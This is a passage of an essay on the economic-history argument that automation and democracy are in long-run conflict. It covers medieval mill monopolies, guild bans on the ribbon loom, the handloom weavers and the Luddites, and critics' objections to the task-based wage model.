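# Automation and democracy in economic history: the argument that they are in long-run conflict, and its critics

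## The argument and the economics behind it

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that workers used to do. Some economists and political scientists argue that it has repeatedly conflicted with democracy for about a thousand years. In their account, machines that replace workers shift power from the majority to the few people who own or control the machines, and ordinary people benefit from such machines only when they have the political power to demand a share of the gains. Their examples range from the mills of medieval lords and the power looms of the Industrial Revolution to industrial robots and artificial intelligence. Economic historians dispute many of these examples, sometimes over the wage figures and sometimes over cause and effect.

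Most of the argument appears in four books. The best known is *Power and Progress* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. *The Technology Trap*, by Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford, and *Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, by Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, both came out in 2019. Acemoglu returned to the subject alone in *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026).

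The argument that these books share, or partly share, has three steps:

1. Automation changes what workers earn and how much bargaining power they have, meaning their ability to win a larger share of what they produce through scarcity, unions, law or votes.
2. The change in pay and bargaining power changes democratic institutions: votes, the right to organise, and limits on rulers.
3. Political institutions decide which technology comes next, because those who hold power choose which machines to develop, adopt or ban.

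A historical case can support one step of the argument but not another. If workers in a trade lose their living to a machine and the constitution doesn't change, that is evidence for step one and against step two. A parliament can also extend the vote after a war without automation playing any part. If a king bans a loom to keep the peace in a town where wages have not yet changed, that supports only step three.

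Writers also differ in what they count as democracy. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, counts a country as democratic if all men can vote and elections are competitive. Acemoglu's idea is wider. Dizikes (2026), in *Retooling to help democracy revive*, quotes him calling trade union participation "a very important form of local governance". A country that legalises unions while most people still cannot vote becomes more democratic by Acemoglu's measure but not by Boix's.

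Some of the thousand-year history concerns technology in general rather than automation. Acemoglu and Johnson open with a list of inventions that brought "nothing like shared prosperity", including the ocean-going ships that carried enslaved Africans and the chemistry that produced both fertiliser and poison gas. The ships and the gas did grave harm, but not by taking over workers' tasks, so they are weak evidence about automation.

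### Four versions

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that powerful people, rather than the state of knowledge, determine whether societies use what they know to replace workers or to make them more useful. The powerful usually choose in line with their own interests, often sincerely believing that what suits them suits everyone. Other people gain when unions, elections and labour law constrain those choices. On their account, such pressure in nineteenth-century Britain changed both how employers set wages and which kinds of invention society developed. This is mainly a claim about step three, the influence of politics on technology.

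The same book also contains a passage that supports the opposite view. It quotes John Thelwall, an eighteenth-century radical, who thought that crowding people together would teach them to make demands: "every large workshop and manufactory is a sort of political society". If Thelwall was right, the factory that took over a craftsman's skilled tasks also gave workers somewhere to organise. Machinery could then cut workers' pay while adding to their political strength.

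Frey begins with the claim that workers fight machines that replace them, and that rulers' response decides whether the machines are used. The "technology trap" of the title, as Frey explained in Aviva Investors' *The technology trap* (2019), is the long period before the Industrial Revolution when the ruling class frequently blocked or banned new techniques because politically influential craft guilds would not tolerate threats to their members' jobs. A review in FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers* adds that rulers also did so because they feared upheaval. According to Frey and Rahbari in *Automation and its enemies* (2019), British governments were the first to side with inventors against rioting workers, which "might explain" why Britain industrialised first.

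Frey and *Power and Progress* are hard to read as one theory. In Frey's account, sustained growth began in the country where workers lost the political contest, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson argue that growth reaches everyone only when workers have power. The two are compatible only if workers' power slows the arrival of machines and later spreads the gains from them. Frey reconciles these effects by distinguishing technologies that replace workers from enabling ones, which let a worker produce more. A review published by the LSE quotes him on factory electrification, which workers and unions did not resist. Instead, they "battled to maximise their gains from progress".

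Boix (2022) argues in *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, an article that condenses his book, that production technology shapes politics. He names three kinds of capitalism after Manchester, Detroit and Silicon Valley, and defines each by the kind of labour its technology requires. In his account, Manchester's mills relied on unskilled workers. Wages were low and inequality was rising, so the propertied had good reason to fear a majority that could vote to tax them, and full democracy "remained out of the question". Detroit's assembly lines required large numbers of semi-skilled workers, whose pay rose until incomes were fairly equal. The rich then had less to lose from an election defeat, and universal suffrage became possible. Silicon Valley's software favours the highly educated and makes routine work redundant, and the political consensus of the Detroit years has weakened.

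Boix warns against reading this "in a deterministic way", since governments can soften the effects of technology, and rich countries have more means to do so. But he firmly attributes the levelling of incomes in the twentieth century to demand for a more skilled workforce, and says neither war nor unions can explain it. This directly contradicts Acemoglu and Johnson, who give unions and votes a large part of the credit for shared growth. If Boix is right, workers in the Detroit years gained mostly because of the machines they happened to work with.

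Acemoglu comes closer to Boix's view in his 2026 book, which states that automation "severs the link between mass production and shared prosperity". He explained the mechanism in a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. After the Second World War, a firm that wanted to sell more cars or fridges had to hire more people. Democratic governments and strong unions kept it from coercing or cheating them, so growth raised wages. Liberal democracy needs people's willing support in a way that dictatorship does not, and rising wages secured that support. Digital automation then let firms expand without hiring. Acemoglu also blames a politically dominant group of college-educated people, who "sowed the seeds of widespread inequality", according to the book's summary on the website of the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative.

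Boix and Acemoglu, in his later work, mostly claim that automation drives politics, while *Power and Progress* and Frey's account of the centuries before 1750 mostly claim that politics drives automation. But none of them claims only one direction. Frey and Rahbari also connect robots with votes for Donald Trump, and Acemoglu and Johnson hold that whoever steers technology gains power by doing so. This last idea means that causation runs both ways, which makes the argument harder to test, because automation and weak workers will appear together whichever came first.

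### Why wages need not follow productivity

Step one conflicts with the belief that higher productivity always raises wages, which Acemoglu and Johnson call the productivity bandwagon. Many economists have held this belief since Adam Smith, who expected wages to rise considerably as machinery improved. They reason that a firm that becomes more productive wants to sell more, so it hires more workers. When many firms hire at once, they bid up wages.

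This does sometimes happen. In 1899, American carmakers employed a few thousand people and made 2,500 cars. By the 1920s they employed more than 400,000, and their growth raised wages in the rest of the economy too. Acemoglu and Johnson do not deny this, but they argue that either link can break.

Higher productivity does not always lead firms to hire more, because average productivity can rise while marginal productivity does not. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add, and employers use it to decide whether to hire and what to pay. Acemoglu and Johnson retell an old joke about the factory of the future, which employs a man to feed a dog and the dog to keep the man away from the equipment. If that factory makes 1,000 units a day with its one employee and would still make 990 with nobody there, its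 average productivity is 1,000 and its marginal productivity is 10. A faster machine might raise the average to 2,000 and leave marginal productivity at 10.

Industrial robots are a milder version. A carmaker that brings out a better model needs more welders and painters to meet demand, but buying robots that weld and paint reduces that need while raising output per worker.

Whether automation leaves workers as a whole worse off depends on how much other work it creates. A large fall in costs can increase sales so much that the firm hires more people for the jobs its machines cannot do. It can also create work for suppliers and related industries, as cheap cars did for oil and steel. Acemoglu and Johnson use the term "so-so automation" for automation that saves too little to do either. Their example is the supermarket self-checkout, which moves the scanning from a cashier to the customer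 and hardly makes groceries cheaper.

The stronger remedy is new tasks, meaning new kinds of work that people do better than machines. Ford's assembly lines automated a good deal of work, but they also needed designers, machine operators, technicians and clerks. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) argue that automation and new tasks stayed roughly in balance in the United States for much of the twentieth century. After about 1970, they argue, automation continued at the same pace while the creation of new tasks slowed, especially for workers without a four-year degree.

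Wages may not rise even when firms want more labour. Acemoglu and Johnson give three reasons. First, a slaveholder who wants more work can use force instead of pay. Second, an employer without rivals need not raise wages, as when peasants are bound to the land and cannot leave to work for someone else. Third, when a firm earns more than a normal return on its capital, pay depends partly on how workers and owners bargain over the surplus. American baseball made good money from television in the 1950s and early 1960s while players earned modest salaries. From the late 1960s the players found ways to bargain harder, and owners had to share. Politics therefore affects wages, because law and votes decide much of who may coerce workers, leave an employer or organise.

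### The model in numbers

Acemoglu developed the formal version with the economist Pascual Restrepo. It treats production as a long list of tasks, each of which goes either to workers or to machines. The labour share is the part of national income, or of an industry's income, that goes to workers. In the simplest version it equals the share of tasks that workers do, and the wage follows:

wage = labour share × output per worker

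Standard textbook models contain the same equation. The most common uses the Cobb–Douglas function, in which output is *Y* = *A* × *K*^(1−*s*) × *L*^*s*, where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is the general level of technology and *s* is a fixed number between zero and one. One more worker adds *s* × *Y*/*L*, so marginal productivity is always the same fraction of average productivity. If *A* rises by a tenth while capital and labour stay the same, wages also rise by a tenth. The bandwagon is guaranteed in this model because technology can change *A* but not *s*, whereas in the task model automation changes *s*.

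Suppose workers do 60 per cent of tasks and earn 60 per cent of income. If output per worker is 100, the wage is 60. Machines then take over some tasks, and the workers' share drops to 50 per cent. For the wage to stay at 60, output per worker has to reach 120, since half of 120 is 60. If output per worker rises by less than 20 per cent, workers are worse off.

| Case | Labour share | Output per worker | Wage | Income of capital owners, per worker |
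|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Automation, output up 10% | 50% | 110 | 55 | 55 |
| Automation, output up 20% | 50% | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Automation and new tasks, output up 10% | 58% | 110 | 63.8 | 46.2 |

With a 10 per cent gain, the wage falls from 60 to 55, or about 8 per cent, while the income of capital owners rises by more than a third. If new tasks bring the workers' share back up to 58 per cent, the same gain raises the wage by about 6 per cent. The break-even share is a little under 55 per cent, so the wage can rise even if new tasks undo only part of the displacement. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) quotes an 1821 letter in which David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, described the limiting case: if machinery could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour. The workers' share would then be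 zero, and so would the wage, at any level of output.

Labour's share of income times output per worker equals the average wage by definition, provided that everyone counted is a wage earner. The step from tasks to shares, however, requires several assumptions.

The calculation assumes that each task takes a fixed share of spending. If people cannot easily do without the things that workers still make, spending shifts towards those things as machine-made goods get cheaper, and the labour share falls by less than ten points. The calculation also assumes that workers who lose one task find another, so there is no unemployment, and that new tasks do not change the 10 per cent gain in output. It treats all workers as alike, although in practice an average fall of 8 per cent in wages could ruin one trade and leave the others unaffected. The wage in the table is the real product wage, which is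 money wages divided by the price of what the economy produces. Living standards depend on the real consumption wage, which is money wages divided by the cost of what workers buy. The two can diverge for decades in a country where workers make cloth but spend their wages on bread.

The argument also assumes that employers have to pay workers what they add at the margin. Suppose instead that employers in the first row's economy have the legal power to hold the wage at 60, and that output per worker rises to 110 without any automation. The labour share falls to 54.5 per cent. An observer with only the national accounts could not tell this from automation of about a tenth of the workers' tasks. A falling labour share is therefore poor evidence for step one unless something rules out a loss of bargaining power.

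The most important qualification is that the high returns machine owners earn in the second row attract investment. Acemoglu and Johnson accept in a footnote that average and marginal productivity do move together when doubling all inputs doubles output and the cost of capital stays constant however much of it firms demand. Better machines lower costs, and competition passes on the saving. If capital gets no more than before, the gain must go to labour. Under those conditions firms would keep adding machines until output per worker had risen past the 20 per cent mark. A lasting fall in wages thus requires capital to stay scarce or expensive. Optimists can fairly call the second row a transition, but it can be a long one. By many estimates, wages in the Industrial Revolution took more than an average working lifetime to catch up, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues note in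 a passage that Acemoglu and Johnson quote.

Tyler Cowen, an economist and podcast host, challenged the argument in an interview with Acemoglu, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026). He argued that automation created the link between mass production and shared prosperity. He cited a study of France up to 2019 by Barany, Patel and Siegel, in which automation did not reduce the labour share, and said that the American share had fallen only from 62 to 60 per cent if pay in company stock is counted. By the arithmetic above, a 3.3 per cent rise in output per worker would be enough to keep wages from falling, and the United States has had far more growth than that.

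Acemoglu conceded some of the point about wages but maintained that automation lowers the labour share in the firms and sectors that adopt it, adding that "that doesn't mean reduce the wage". National figures combine the effects of automation with those of new tasks, which he estimates account for 40 to 50 per cent of the work Americans do now. His answer is consistent with the model, since a two-point net fall could result from a large displacement and a nearly equal recovery. But if every rise in wages is attributed to new tasks and every fall to automation, no wage figure could count against the theory. Cowen came close to this objection when he observed that new tasks often come from machines too, and Acemoglu agreed. Measuring new tasks separately from wages, for instance by tracking when new occupations appear, would address the problem. Acemoglu conceded that his work with Restrepo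 had lacked very good measures of new tasks, and pointed to better data from the economist David Autor and co-authors.

### What would count as evidence

The easiest check on step one is timing. Pay should fall after the machine arrives, in the trade whose tasks it takes over, and a decline that began a decade earlier needs another cause. It helps more to compare districts that have many machines with districts that have few, or a trade that machines entered with a similar one that they did not. Even then, districts that buy machines differ in other ways. They may have more expensive labour or more exposure to foreign trade. Economists therefore look for an instrumental variable, which affects the supposed cause but does not directly affect the outcome. An example is a feature of the soil or landscape that made a machine useful in one county and useless in the next.

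The second step needs more evidence, because it links an economic change to a political one, and both have many causes. The political change should come after the economic one and be largest where machines affected workers most, and there should be some evidence that it happened through pay or bargaining power. Riots show that people were angry, but not that institutions changed. One well-known theory connects the two changes by arguing that elites grant the vote to prevent a revolution, but war, party rivalry and revolutions abroad can also influence elites. The franchise is also hard to study by comparing districts, because a national law changes everywhere on the same day, so researchers who make such comparisons usually have to study protests, petitions or election results instead.

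Boix names trade, deregulation and cultural discontent as the main rivals to automation as an explanation for recent decades. He also traces globalisation to cheaper transport and communication, which would make trade another effect of technology. That may be sound history, but it makes the effects of automation harder to separate from those of trade. A factory that moves abroad still employs people to do the tasks, so its closure at home is not automation.

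Evidence for step three would come from comparing places that had access to the same machines but had different politics. In the interview with Cowen, Acemoglu gave the example of carmakers in Japan, South Korea and to some extent Germany, which, unlike American firms, redesigned jobs to create new tasks when they brought in robots. This is the right kind of comparison, but he gave no figures and did not show that unions or law made the difference. The main rival explanation is prices. Where labour is scarce, machines are profitable under any form of government, and Acemoglu accepts that automation is sometimes a response to scarcity.

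Showing that power kept a society from inventing something is even harder, because the evidence would be a machine that nobody built. Acemoglu and Johnson come closest with the steam engine. Jacob Leupold described a high-pressure engine in 1720, but the leading engineers of the century ignored it and worked on low-pressure designs. High pressure became the standard in the nineteenth century. The episode is good evidence that a belief shared among inventors can delay a workable design for decades, but it gives no reason to think that engineers would have adopted this one sooner if coal miners had been able to vote.

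## Mills, lords and banned machines before 1750

The mill is the oldest machine in the argument. Medieval households lived mostly on grain, and because flour spoils quickly, they had to grind a little almost every day. Where there was no powered mill, women did the work by hand, turning one stone on another. Grinding a family's daily flour took at least an hour, according to van Bavel, Buringh and Dijkman (2015) in *Immovable capital goods in medieval Muslim lands*.

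A water mill used a river instead. The current turned an upright wheel, gears passed the motion to a millstone, and one miller could serve a whole village. Even early mills produced about two horsepower, enough to free 30 to 60 people from grinding, as Munro (2002) reports in *Industrial Energy from Water-Mills in the European Economy, Fifth to Eighteenth Centuries*. Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of 1086, lists 6,082 mills, or about one for every 330 people if England had two million inhabitants. Windmills, which appear in English records from the 1180s, did the same job where streams were weak. Carpenters balanced the whole wooden body on a post so the miller could turn it to face the wind.

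Most of the labour that mills saved was unpaid housework, so few people lost wages to them. The quarrel was over who would benefit from the hours saved. In medieval England, a water mill cost 20 to 40 pounds to build and a hand mill a pound or less, so a lord usually paid for the water mill. He recovered the money through multure, a toll that the miller took out of each customer's grain. The Mills Archive, in *Medieval mills and milling*, puts the toll at between a thirtieth and a tenth. Many lords also claimed "suit of mill", a customary right to make the people of the manor grind their grain only at the lord's mill.

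At a toll of one twentieth, a family gave up about 18 days' worth of grain a year and avoided at least 365 hours of grinding. Many families might have accepted that exchange freely, but lords with suit of mill made it compulsory. In the thirteenth century St Albans Abbey confiscated four hand mills at a single court sitting. In 1290 two people on the manor of Chalgrave in Bedfordshire were fined sixpence and threepence for not using the lord's mill.

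Lords seem to have cared more about losing customers than about hand mills as such. In 1243, according to Banyard's *Milling through the ages*, John of the Mills took a married couple, Martin of Feltham and Agnes of Staines, to court over the hand mill they used at home. The couple won, on condition that they did not grind other people's grain.

### The dean's windmill

Jocelin of Brakelond, a monk of Bury St Edmunds in Suffolk, recorded a fiercer dispute in his chronicle, which Fordham University publishes online in translation. The Mills Archive dates the dispute to 1191. A dean named Herbert had built a windmill without asking Samson, the abbot. Samson was so angry when he heard that he would hardly eat or speak. The next morning, after mass, he ordered the abbey's carpenters to pull the mill down and store the timber.

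Herbert came and argued that the law let him build on his own freehold and that nobody should be denied the profit of the wind. He said he would grind only his own corn, so the neighbouring mills would lose nothing. Samson thanked him "as much as if you had cut off both my feet". He said that not even the king could build anything within the abbey's jurisdiction without the consent of the abbot and monks. He also thought the mill would do harm, because the townspeople would take their corn to it and he could not lawfully stop them, since they were free men. Herbert gave in, and by the time the abbey's men arrived, his own servants had taken the mill down.

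Samson could not force free townspeople to use his mill, so he protected his monopoly by making sure they had no other nearby. Herbert had land and servants himself, so this was one privileged man shutting out another, though the townspeople also lost a choice of miller. Jocelin belonged to the abbot's monastery and had no obvious reason to improve Herbert's arguments, which makes his record of them more credible.

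City Journal's review of *Power and Progress* objects that Acemoglu and Johnson play down government coercion in such cases, because the king's courts upheld the monasteries' monopolies. The Bury case only partly fits this description, because Samson invoked the abbey's own jurisdiction, even against the king, although earlier kings had granted that jurisdiction. The abbot still owed his gain to a legal privilege. Under different law, a windmill could have enriched Herbert and made grinding cheaper for the town.

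### How much the lords' mills took

Historians of milling disagree about how common these monopolies were, as Winter (2026) describes in *Economics, politics, and custom at the country mill*. Marc Bloch and Pierre Dockès described suit of mill as a pervasive instrument of oppression. Richard Holt replied that in England only unfree tenants owed it. John Langdon then found that free tenants owed it too, and he also called it pervasive, though with many local exceptions.

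Yet Langdon estimated that manorial mills made up only 40 per cent of the milling sector in England south of the Humber in the fourteenth century, and a larger share in the north. The rest consisted of town mills, mills that had passed to tenants, and private horse mills and hand mills. Banyard cites another estimate that people still ground about a fifth of all grain at home. In the south-west, mills brought in on average 8 per cent of a manor's income.

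Adam Lucas estimates that church mills made up about 43 per cent of England's powered mills. Slavin (2015), reviewing Lucas's *Ecclesiastical Lordship, Seigneurial Power and Commercialization of Milling in Medieval England*, reports that monks were often reluctant to build new mills, contrary to the legend that they were technical pioneers. Benedictines and Cistercians could be as oppressive as any lay lord, while Augustinian canons rarely held suit of mill and took much less.

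As a rough calculation, if manorial mills ground 40 per cent of the grain and took a twentieth of it, their tolls came to 2 per cent of all grain ground, or 4 per cent at a toll of one tenth. This was a real burden for people who lived close to hunger, but it is too small to explain why they stayed poor, since rents, labour services and tithes took far more from them.

Mills cannot have added much to output per person in these centuries either. The Mills Archive estimates that their number rose from about 6,000 in 1086 to a peak of about 10,000 in the early fourteenth century. The population at least doubled over the same period, so there were fewer mills per person, although the later ones may have been bigger.

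The mill is better evidence for step three, the claim that institutions shape technology. Holt believed that English lords preferred the powerful vertical wheel because they wanted a monopoly. Horizontal wheels needed no gears, so they were simpler and cheaper. They do not appear in surviving English manorial accounts, which begin in the thirteenth century, but Munro notes that they remained common in Italy, southern France and Spain, especially where landlords were weaker.

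In a second comparison, within the Muslim world, van Bavel and his co-authors found that water mills had largely disappeared from Egypt, Syria and Iraq by the fifteenth century but survived in Iran and north-west Africa. Neither religion nor ignorance can explain the difference, since all these regions were Muslim and knew the technology. *Mills, cranes, and the great divergence*, which compares the Middle East with western Europe, also rejects explanations based on wages and the cost of capital, and instead emphasises lordship and secure property rights. This supports Acemoglu and Johnson's view that power decides which machines a society uses, but it complicates their moral, because the secure lordship that let landowners keep the gain also gave them a reason to build the mills.

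### Wages after the Black Death

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that mills and other improvements raised farm output but not peasants' wages or living standards, because lords could force people to work. Much of the surplus went into cathedrals and monasteries. According to CEPR's review of their book, this building lowered living standards and used up resources that could have gone into raising productivity.

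Paul Seabright, an economist at Toulouse, rejected the book's claim that "most of the additional output went to a small elite" in the TLS (2023). Peasants' real wages in western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death, the plague that killed more than a third of England's people in the late 1340s, so elites could not hold them at subsistence. Wages began to fall again more than a century later, when population had grown but lords had not restored feudalism. Seabright thinks the cause matters because a society that blames elites for every bad outcome will choose the wrong remedies.

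The best-known wage series, published by Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins in 1956, supports him on both movements. It tracks the real wages of building craftsmen in southern England, based on their daily pay and the price of a basket of food, drink, fuel and cloth. With the third quarter of the fifteenth century set at 100, real wages were typically between 50 and 70 in the early fourteenth century and about 40 around 1600. For a generation after the plague, prices rose almost as fast as pay, and the large gains came only after the mid-1370s, when grain became cheaper. English lords did not begin large-scale leasing of the land they had farmed directly until the 1380s.

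Builders' day rates are an imperfect guide to peasant incomes, both because many peasants lived mainly off their own plots and because nobody knows how many days a year a builder worked. In *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2015) found that women hired by the year did not share in the rise in wages after the plague.

Seabright's evidence does not refute all of the original claim, because his account begins with the Black Death, where Acemoglu and Johnson's account of the mills ends. Both could be right about their own centuries. But the low wages before 1348 fit his explanation as well as theirs, because population grew quickly between 1086 and 1300, and crowding would have held down wages even under generous lords.

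Wages rose without democracy, which is the harder problem for the argument. No English labourer of 1400 had a vote or a legal union. Labour scarcity alone gave workers bargaining power, because a lord who treated them badly could lose them to a neighbour.

Defenders of an institutional explanation can reply that labour scarcity also gave lords a stronger motive for coercion. English lords tried to hold wages down through a royal ordinance of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351, which ordered workers to accept the wages usual before the plague and allowed the authorities to punish those who refused. Wages still rose, though slowly. Lords further east had more success. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that similar population losses led to free labour in western Europe but harsher serfdom east of the Elbe because the balance of power between lords and peasants differed. The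 comparison is imperfect because eastern serfdom tightened mostly from the late fifteenth century onwards, when grain exports had become profitable. It still shows that labour scarcity is not enough to free peasants if they cannot leave.

Mill monopolies followed the same course as wages. Braddick and Winter, in *Mill litigation in the equity side of the Exchequer c.1558 to 1815*, note that cases over suit of mill became rarer after the Black Death, when tenants could demand freedoms and many mills had lost their business. In the late sixteenth century, with labour plentiful again and inflation reducing their incomes, lords once more found it worthwhile to enforce the custom. Winter found that the mills at Bovey Tracey in Devon were worth £110 a year in 1722, nearly a quarter of the manor's income. That share, though from only one manor, is about three times the fourteenth-century average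 for the region.

### The stocking frame and the ribbon loom

Lords forced people to use mills, which saved labour. In Frey's account of the centuries before 1750, however, rulers and guilds kept labour-saving machines out for fear of unrest.

His most famous example is the stocking frame, a knitting machine that William Lee invented in 1589. Lee asked Elizabeth I for a patent, and she supposedly refused because the machine would take away her poor subjects' work and turn them into beggars. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) writes only that she is "reputed" to have said so, and relies on Frey for the detail that hosiers' guilds had lobbied her. The familiar versions of her speech come from nineteenth-century histories of the hosiery trade, written more than two hundred years later.

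The story is weak evidence that royal policy held the machine back. Even if the queen did say it, refusing Lee a patent did not ban the frame. A patent would have given him the sole right to profit from it, and without one anybody could build it. Lee took his invention to France, but framework knitting became established in England too, and in 1657 Oliver Cromwell's government granted the London framework knitters a charter.

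Frey's claim about looms is better supported. Frey and Rahbari write that "a host of European cities" banned automatic looms in the seventeenth century because they feared unrest, but the paper names no cities. The ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once, fits the description. Karl Marx listed restrictions on it in *Capital* (1867). Riots by ribbon weavers led Leiden's town council to ban it. The Dutch States General restricted it from 1623 and permitted it, with conditions, in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676, and an imperial edict of 1685 banned it throughout Germany.

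Dated laws are much better evidence than a remembered speech. The emperor had to renew the edict in 1719, presumably because people were using the loom despite the ban. Marx also repeats a story that the authorities in Danzig had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. It is less reliable, because it comes from an Italian writer who in 1636 was repeating another man's account of events fifty years earlier.

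Some towns rejected machines to protect the quality of their goods rather than the jobs of guild members. Fulling, the pounding of woollen cloth to thicken it, was heavy work that men did with their feet until water-driven hammers replaced them. English clothmakers adopted the fulling mill and gained a good deal from it, but the leading cloth towns of the Low Countries avoided it until the sixteenth century. Munro calculates that these towns were "perfectly rational", because the hammers damaged the fine cloth in which they specialised. They later adopted the mills for different kinds of textile.

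### Did guilds stifle invention?

Joel Mokyr agrees with Frey that guilds systematically opposed machines that replaced labour or made skills worthless. S. R. Epstein argued in 1998 that guilds were more selective, supporting techniques that strengthened their market position and resisting those that weakened it. Schneider and Vipond report both positions without choosing between them.

Both sides would expect a guild to fight a loom that let outsiders undercut its members, but they disagree about machines that members could own and profit from. Munro's work on silk gives Epstein some support, since medieval silk producers adopted water power, which made their product better as well as cheaper. The surviving records make the dispute hard to settle. Bans were recorded as decrees, but a guild's quiet adoption of a new tool may have left no record, so a list of bans exaggerates guild hostility.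 But inventors who gave up because they expected a ban also left no record, which would hide some of the damage that Mokyr and Frey have in mind.

Whatever the guilds' overall effect, the ribbon loom bans fit poorly with the claim that automation and democracy are in conflict. Emperors and town councils that answered to no broad electorate protected workers from a machine, and the workers' influence came from guild membership and the threat of riot. Politics still steered technology, as step three requires, but without democracy.

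Rulers may have treated mills and ribbon looms differently because they profited from the mills but not from the looms. A lord collected the toll from his own mill, so he confiscated hand mills to keep it busy. The profits of a ribbon loom went to a manufacturer, while the town council had to deal with the rioters. Workers were protected from machines only as long as rulers feared disorder more than they valued the machines, and British textile workers lost this protection after 1800.

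## The handloom weavers and the Luddites, 1780 to 1840

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn on a wheel took more than 50,000 hours of work. Around 1780, Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, cut this to 2,000 hours. A mule with 100 spindles cut it to 1,000 hours by about 1790, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Acemoglu and Johnson give these figures in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*.

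Weavers still turned the yarn into cloth by hand, so cheap yarn put them in great demand. In an 1828 account reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook, the cotton manufacturer William Radcliffe wrote that when the old loom-shops were full, people repaired barns and cart-houses, cut windows into their blank walls and put looms there too. Britain had about 108,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1788 and 184,000 in 1806. In the best years, they reputedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Machines in spinning had raised pay in weaving, as the task model allows.

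A handloom weaver's pay fell from about 240 old pence (one pound) a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Factory pay in the cotton industry hardly changed between 1806 and 1820, rising from 121 pence to 124, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less. A parliamentary committee of 1835 found that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds in the years 1818 to 1825. Yet the number of handloom weavers kept rising, to about 240,000 in 1820, and began to fall only after 1831.

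### Petitions, Luddites and Peterloo

The weavers turned to Parliament for a legal minimum wage. George Rose, a minister, proposed a bill in May 1808, but told MPs that he was doing so to oblige the weavers rather than from his own conviction. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, several members replied that employers would dismiss workers, and Rose gave up the bill the same day. According to William Cunningham's history *The Industrial Revolution*, MPs had given a minimum-wage bill a much friendlier hearing in 1795, and many cotton employers would have accepted a minimum in 1808 because small masters were undercutting them.

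In 1811 more than 40,000 people signed a petition from Manchester. According to Hansard, petitioners from Bolton reported that weavers who still had work could not earn more than five shillings a week. Weavers also wanted limits on who could enter the trade and how many apprentices a master could take. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told the Commons that such limits would injure both the weavers and the country. A select committee rejected every proposal. In its report, printed in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, the committee declared that Parliament could not interfere with the freedom of trade without violating "general principles of the first importance". Eleven days later an MP told the House that 25,400 people in and around Manchester had received parish relief that year.

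Parliament then removed existing protections. In 1813 it repealed the part of an Elizabethan statute that let magistrates fix wages, and in 1814 it repealed the apprenticeship rules. Bolton's weavers petitioned against the 1813 repeal. The wage clauses had long been out of use, as Cunningham points out, so their repeal can't explain why pay fell. But it took away a legal claim that the weavers had hoped to revive.

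Machine-breaking began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire within a year. The machine-breakers called themselves Luddites, after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. In April 1812 crowds attacked a power-loom mill at Middleton and burned another at Westhoughton. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the troubled districts and made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

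Only some of the Luddites were fighting automation. The Nottinghamshire knitters worked on stocking frames, which William Lee had invented more than two centuries earlier. They objected to employers who cut rates, hired untrained workers and used wide frames to make cheap stockings cut from flat cloth. Yorkshire's croppers were more clearly fighting automation. They trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and they smashed machines that did the same job.

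The failed petitions led many weavers to demand reform of Parliament itself. On 16 August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered to call for it at St Peter's Field in Manchester, which was one of the largest towns in the country but had no MP of its own. Cavalry charged the crowd, killing at least 15 people and injuring hundreds. Critics named the massacre Peterloo, after Waterloo. Parliament responded with the Six Acts, which restricted public meetings and the radical press.

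This episode fits the argument better than any other. Inventors had built a machine that did the weavers' work, and the weavers' pay fell by more than half. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law banned unions. The state refused to set a minimum wage, repealed the old rules and used soldiers against protesters. On the Continent, town councils had banned the ribbon loom because they feared riots, but the British government was able and willing to protect machines with troops.

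### Too few power looms

The timing weakens the argument that power looms drove down handloom weavers' pay, because piece rates for muslin weaving in Bolton fell from about 1800, when few power looms were in use. Edmund Cartwright had patented one in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it without making it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport produced the first commercially successful design in 1803. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and only 14,150 in 1820.

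Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, dates the weavers' best years to 1793–1814, later than Acemoglu and Johnson's 1780–1800. Some of the disagreement comes from how pay is measured, since weavers could make up for a lower piece rate by working longer, and pay varied by type of cloth. But on either dating, weavers' pay began to fall before power looms were common.

By Allen's technical figures, a power loom in about 1820 ran at much the same speed as a good handweaver, around 65 passes of the shuttle a minute after allowing for stoppages. If a factory ran the loom for 72 hours a week, it did the work of roughly one and a half handweavers, who Allen assumes worked 47.5 hours each. By 1833 power looms were faster, at between 76 and 100 passes a minute.

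| Year | Power looms | Equivalent in handweavers | Actual handloom weavers | Weekly earnings of a weaving family near Colne, Lancashire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 2,400 | under 4,000 | 212,000 | 52 shillings (1814) |
| 1820 | 14,150 | about 21,000 | 240,000 | 23 shillings |
| 1833 | 100,000 | about 180,000 to 230,000 | 213,000 | 12 shillings |

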